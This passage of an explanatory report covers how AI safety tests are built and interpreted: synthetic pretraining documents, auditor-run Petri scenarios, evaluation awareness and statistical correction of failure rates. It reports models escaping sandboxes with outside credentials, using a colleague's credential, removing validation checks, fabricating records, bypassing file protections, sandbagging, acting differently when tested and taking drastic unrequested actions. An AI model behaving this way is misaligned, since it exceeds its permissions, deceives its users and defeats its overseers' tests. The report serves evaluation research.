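| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the better evidence of generalisation, because the model hadn't trained on documents written for those situations. It also had to apply what it learned from stories and articles to multiple-choice questions, though this is only a moderate change of format because all four models had practised other multiple-choice questions late in pretraining. Choosing between two described actions is also easier than behaving well over a long task without listed options.

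The documents about aligned AI were deliberately unfaithful to the proportions of real discussion of AI. Training on the real proportions gave the 45% and 40% in the first row. Here, the developer wants the model to behave as the documents describe, whether or not any existing system does. The two sets of documents were similar in number and genre, so their opposite effects must come mainly from the conduct they describe.

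The comparison doesn't separate the effects of realism and variety, because both sets mixed the same genres and neither was compared with a less plausible or more uniform version. Tang and colleagues varied the wording of invented documents, though for a much simpler trait. They trained teachers on documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal, then trained students to match the teachers' word probabilities. Putting the statements about bears in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its transfer to the student. Moving them from the end of each document to the start also substantially reduced transfer, but left the teacher about as biased. Testing only the teacher can therefore miss some effects of a document's form.

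Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article-based questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The early documents thus had a lasting effect, and they lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. But the model that had trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, although it had chosen it more often before the further training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

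## Generated test cases in safety evaluation

Tice and colleagues' test questions were themselves synthetic. Few real tasks offer a chance to deceive a developer or avoid shutdown, so the share of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action doesn't estimate how often it would misbehave in use. The test did show that models would choose such actions in some situations.

Generated test cases need to be in realistic proportions when they are used to estimate how often a failure happens in use, but not when they are used to test whether it can happen at all.

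### Whether a failure can happen, and how often

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a glass door in one simulated building out of a thousand. If the simulated door produces the same sensor readings as a real one would, the designers have found a fault, even if glass doors are rare. They can then fill the test set with glass doors to study the fault. The failing case only has to be possible in use, or close enough to a possible case that the same failure would occur there. The verdict that the robot failed also has to be correct.

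Safety testers use this freedom to build situations that rarely arise. Anthropic simulates high-stakes situations because they are likely to expose behaviour that ordinary testing with real users would miss. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the company tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures help to compare the models but don't estimate how often any of them escapes in ordinary use, where few tasks require it.

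OpenAI uses models called "auditor agents" to search for misbehaviour in other models. It gives them a lot of computing power and lets them change the task after each attempt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* adds that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how common the problems are in real use. An auditor with ten times as many attempts will probably find more failures in the same model. When OpenAI stress-tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it similarly warned readers not to treat the results as directly representative of real misbehaviour.

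A single failure in an existence test proves that the failure is possible, but a thousand passes provide little evidence about situations the tester didn't think of.

An estimate of how often a chatbot fails depends on the mix of conversations in the test set. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations about medicines and in 1% of other conversations, and 5% of real conversations are about medicines. Its real failure rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%. A generated test set with equal numbers of both kinds would give an estimate of 5.5%, even if every conversation in it were realistic. A developer who knows the real proportions can correct this by reweighting the results. But reweighting doesn't help if the generator leaves out some kind of conversation, or if the chatbot responds differently to artificial users than to real ones.

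### Correcting an estimate with a few human verdicts

Synthetic data alone can't reveal this bias. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) considers a practitioner without real data who trains a model on one part of a generated dataset and tests it on the rest. Both parts contain the generator's mistakes, so the test doesn't count them as errors, as happened with the network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures. The paper recommends testing on data from other, separately trained generators. This reduces the bias, but generators trained on the same real data may still share some mistakes.

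A developer with some real cases can do better. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a few reliable measurements with many automated predictions. For example, a developer with 10,000 real conversations may have only enough staff to read 200, and use an automatic grader, often another language model, to judge the rest.

Let Z be the human verdict on a conversation, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let g(W) be the grader's verdict on conversation W. People and the grader both judge L conversations, and the grader alone judges another U. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimated failure rate is

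(λ/U) Σ g(W) + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg(W)),

where the first sum runs over the U conversations and the second over the L conversations. The developer chooses the weight λ. With λ = 1, the second term is the average amount by which the grader underestimates failures. With λ = 0, the grader drops out and only the human verdicts count.

Suppose the grader flags 2.0% of the 10,000 conversations as failures. People check 200 of the 10,000 and find eight failures (4.0%), while the grader flagged five (2.5%). Excluding the 200 from the larger set hardly changes its 2.0% rate, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 2.0% + (4.0% − 2.5%), or 3.5%. This is lower than the human figure of 4.0% because the grader flagged a larger share of the 200 than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher failure rate than the whole set.

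The uncertainty depends on how often people and the grader flag the same conversations. The intervals in the table are approximate.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts alone | 4.0% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| With the grader, if people confirm all five of its flags | 3.5% | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| With the grader, if people confirm only two | 3.5% | 0.6% to 6.4% |
| The same, with λ = 0.36 | 3.8% | 1.2% to 6.4% |

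A good grader narrows the interval by more than a third, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. A poor grader given full weight makes the interval wider than it would be with the human verdicts alone. With the best choice of λ, the grader can't increase the variance, though a poor one barely reduces it.

For any fixed λ, prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate even if the grader is biased, because the two terms in λg cancel on average. They cancel only if both sets of conversations come from P, so the method does not correct for unrealistic test cases. If a generator wrote the larger set and the grader flagged 6% of it, but would flag only 2% of real conversations, the estimate with λ = 1 would be about 4 points too high.

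### Generated test sets for small subgroups

Some groups have too few real cases to measure a model's error rate precisely. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients, only 20 of whom are over 90, and the model is wrong about four of those. Its error rate in that group is 20%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel et al., 2023) proposes training a generator on the real test data and using it to produce a much larger test set. The generator can help with the oldest patients because it also learns from the other 980 how age, blood pressure and diagnosis vary together. It helps only to the extent that these relationships still hold after 90, and it has to produce correct diagnoses as well as plausible patients.

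Van Breugel and colleagues found that their method, 3S, could estimate a model's performance accurately even when the generator had trained on the same test set. But an estimate from a large synthetic test set can look more precise than it is. With 10,000 generated patients over 90, the standard error from sampling falls to 0.4 points, although the generator has still learned from only 20 real ones. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train several generators and use the differences between their estimates to measure uncertainty. In their experiments, the resulting intervals reliably covered the true performance. However, a mistake shared by all the generators would not widen the interval.

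Some researchers generate test sets with deliberate shifts, such as an older population, to predict how a model might perform elsewhere. The user has to judge whether the assumed shift is realistic. The researchers argue that comparing scenarios can show whether performance improves or worsens, even if the absolute figures are wrong.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) develops a theory of when synthetic data improve estimates of a model's true error from a small, fixed set of real test data. It also describes an earlier procedure that combines a few human labels with many synthetic ones.

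### Checking simulated driving scenes

Developers of driverless cars can't wait for enough real crashes to estimate a rate. Suppose recordings show that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 times per million kilometres, and a cyclist swerves into the car's lane once. In simulation, the car hits the pedestrian in 0.1% of such scenes and the cyclist in 5%. The predicted rate is 20 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.05, or 0.07 collisions per million kilometres. Even if this rate is correct, a fleet that drives 10 million kilometres has about a 50% chance of no such collisions, so its safety record can't confirm the prediction.

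The developer or a regulator can instead check the parts of the calculation separately. They can use more recordings to check the estimate of how often each scene occurs. To check the simulated outcomes, the developer can rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator, restage some of them with dummies on a test track, and compare a measurement available from every run, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.

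The formula for prediction-powered inference applies here too. W is a recorded scene, g(W) is the gap in simulation, and Z is the gap on the track. Suppose the simulated gap averages 3.1 metres over 2,000 recorded scenes, and 40 restaged scenes average 3.0 metres in simulation but 2.6 on the track. The corrected average is then 3.1 + (2.6 − 3.0) = 2.7 metres. Errors in the simulator don't bias this estimate, provided that both sets of scenes are fair samples of real ones and the track reproduces real scenes well.

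A simulator can be accurate on average and still be dangerously wrong, for instance if it slightly overstates the risk on dry roads and greatly understates it on wet ones. A regulator would want separate results for each condition, from scenes the developer hadn't used to tune the simulator. But if a simulated crash also happens on the track, the developer has found a real fault, regardless of how often the scene occurs.

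Developers of language models can similarly check whether better test results lead to better behaviour in use. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed while using a long-running model internally. When models improved on these tests, they also behaved more safely in deployment. OpenAI recommends that tests match the distribution and length of the tasks models carry out in use.

### Scenarios that one language model writes for another

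Testing a language model on long tasks usually requires someone to play the user and simulate the files, emails and programs it works with. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, gives this job to another language model, called the auditor. A human tester writes a short seed instruction that describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. The auditor then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the tested model calls, and adapts as the conversation develops. A third model scores the transcript. Anthropic says this lets researchers test a hypothesis with only minutes of their own work.

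In one scenario from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the tested model has to submit code for review, but the system rejects its credential. A colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file, and using it would complete the task under the colleague's identity.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tests models with 181 seed instructions and notes that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary, so the scores don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

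Artificial scenarios can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A model that recognises a test may take more care than it would in use. It may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. But a model may also do worse because it misunderstands what the tester wants.

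OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that kind of error in a study published on 3 November 2026. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

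Success depended more on what the models thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. Models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, and in 61.3% when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases were only approximately matched and that six models are a small sample.

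The test still helped rank the models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to respect warnings more often in production. Similarly, Odunlami and colleagues found that error on generated images could help rank classifiers. But a developer who used the test to estimate rates would have overestimated how often each model ignored warnings.

### How often models recognise a test

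Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results aren't interchangeable. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues asked models whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools, where human reviewers were almost perfect. On plain conversations, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and people scored 0.81. All the models answered "test" too often, so a model that often suspects a test can't necessarily tell tests from real use reliably.

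A model that can recognise a test when asked may still not think of it during one, so researchers also count how often models mention being tested without being asked. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalls first noticing this in about 1% or 2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports a rate of about 13% for that model.

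In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a broader habit, reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task. They found that it increased while OpenAI trained o3 and newer models to be more capable. The increase appeared in games and ability tests as well as in safety tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore grow without any training on safety tests.

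Counting such remarks misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. For its recent models, Anthropic also examines internal activations. An investigator model with access to them reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it 6 or more out of 10 if a belief that the situation is a test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the following figures from the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model.

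| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, than in those of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI's newest system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

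Researchers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested to find out how it affects behaviour. Anthropic identified internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were active when a scenario seemed fake or suspicious, and weakened them while the model was running. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more in some scenarios. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar experiment in which suppressing awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

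These experiments are imperfect too, because altering a model's internal features may change more than its awareness of tests, but they give some idea of how misleading test results could be. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for offering little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much of the fall in sandbox escapes, from 39% in Mythos 5 to 3.1% in Mythos 5.2, would carry over to real use.

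### Making the scenarios more realistic

*Petri 2.0* distinguishes signs of a test in the environment, such as implausible users or inconsistent tool results, from signs in the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. A tester can remove the signs in the environment, but removing those in the task may also remove the temptation that the test is about.

Anthropic's researchers added a filter that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and they revised the seed instructions by hand. On Claude models, together, the changes lowered voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3% relative to its previous level. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggest this was because some missed the opportunity to misbehave, which the revised scenarios introduced later and surrounded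 with ordinary material. A lower rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean that a scenario has become a weaker test.

Another measure, the realism win rate, is the share of comparisons in which a judge, often a copy of the tested model, finds a test transcript more realistic than a real one. At 50%, the judge would prefer the two equally often. The measure doesn't depend on what the tested model mentions. In research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tests looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, and its rate didn't change significantly.

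In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the tested model to improve the scenario. At each turn, the auditor drafts four messages. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. After two rounds of revision, the four results are compared in pairs, and the winner goes to the tested model.

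| Model tested | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate after revision | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The revised scenarios were less blunt and developed more gradually for every model, but the models responded differently. Ordinary Petri had missed a problem with Sonnet 4.6, which often refused harmful requests made openly but went along with the same kind of harm more often when the request was part of routine work. It had exaggerated a problem with GPT-5.5, whose earlier score came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after discovering wrongdoing. The ordinary scenarios provoked these actions by giving GPT-5.5 a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact, and the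 revised scenarios didn't produce that combination.

Even after revision, the judges preferred the real transcript in at least roughly three-quarters of comparisons. For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the software that developers use to deploy it, such as Claude Code. That alone raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but left the rates for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at about 3%. Combining it with revision worked better than either method alone.

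Making test scenarios realistic uses computing power that testers could use for more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their method with an auditor that used the same amount of computing power for 235 turns across several versions of a conversation, instead of the usual 30 turns. On all three models tested, the worst conversation from the longer search contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic scenarios did, although it looked less realistic. They conclude that more attempts are the better way to find misbehaviour in current models, which rarely seem to be gaming the tests. Realism becomes more important if the tester suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

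Lim and Neo cut a real coding session partway through and have the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering towards a situation such as the rejected credential, so most of the scenario is real. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for scenarios that Petri built from scratch. Across 900 tests of three models, five transcripts showed possible suspicion of a test, and no model stated that suspicion outright. One of 100 unaltered real sessions also showed possible suspicion, so the method did not detectably increase the models' awareness of being tested.

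Even these scenarios don't measure how often models misbehave in use, because the auditor still plants an opportunity to misbehave. Models took that opportunity in 1% to 94% of tests, and the rate depended much more on the scenario than on the model. They used the colleague's credential in only 1% to 6% of tests. To estimate a real rate, a developer would also need to know how often models in use can reach a working credential after their own has failed.

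Another scenario nevertheless exposed a difference between the models. It required them to change a file they had no permission to edit. After Lim and Neo added an explicit instruction not to bypass file protections, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, can act on that finding without knowing how often locked files occur in practice.

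OpenAI gets a more realistic mix of test cases by replaying a fixed set of anonymised production conversations with different models. When a task involves tools, a separate language model simulates the tool results, using recorded results as a guide. Inconsistencies in the simulated results can still reveal that the setting is artificial. Some serious failures may also be too rare to appear in ordinary conversations.
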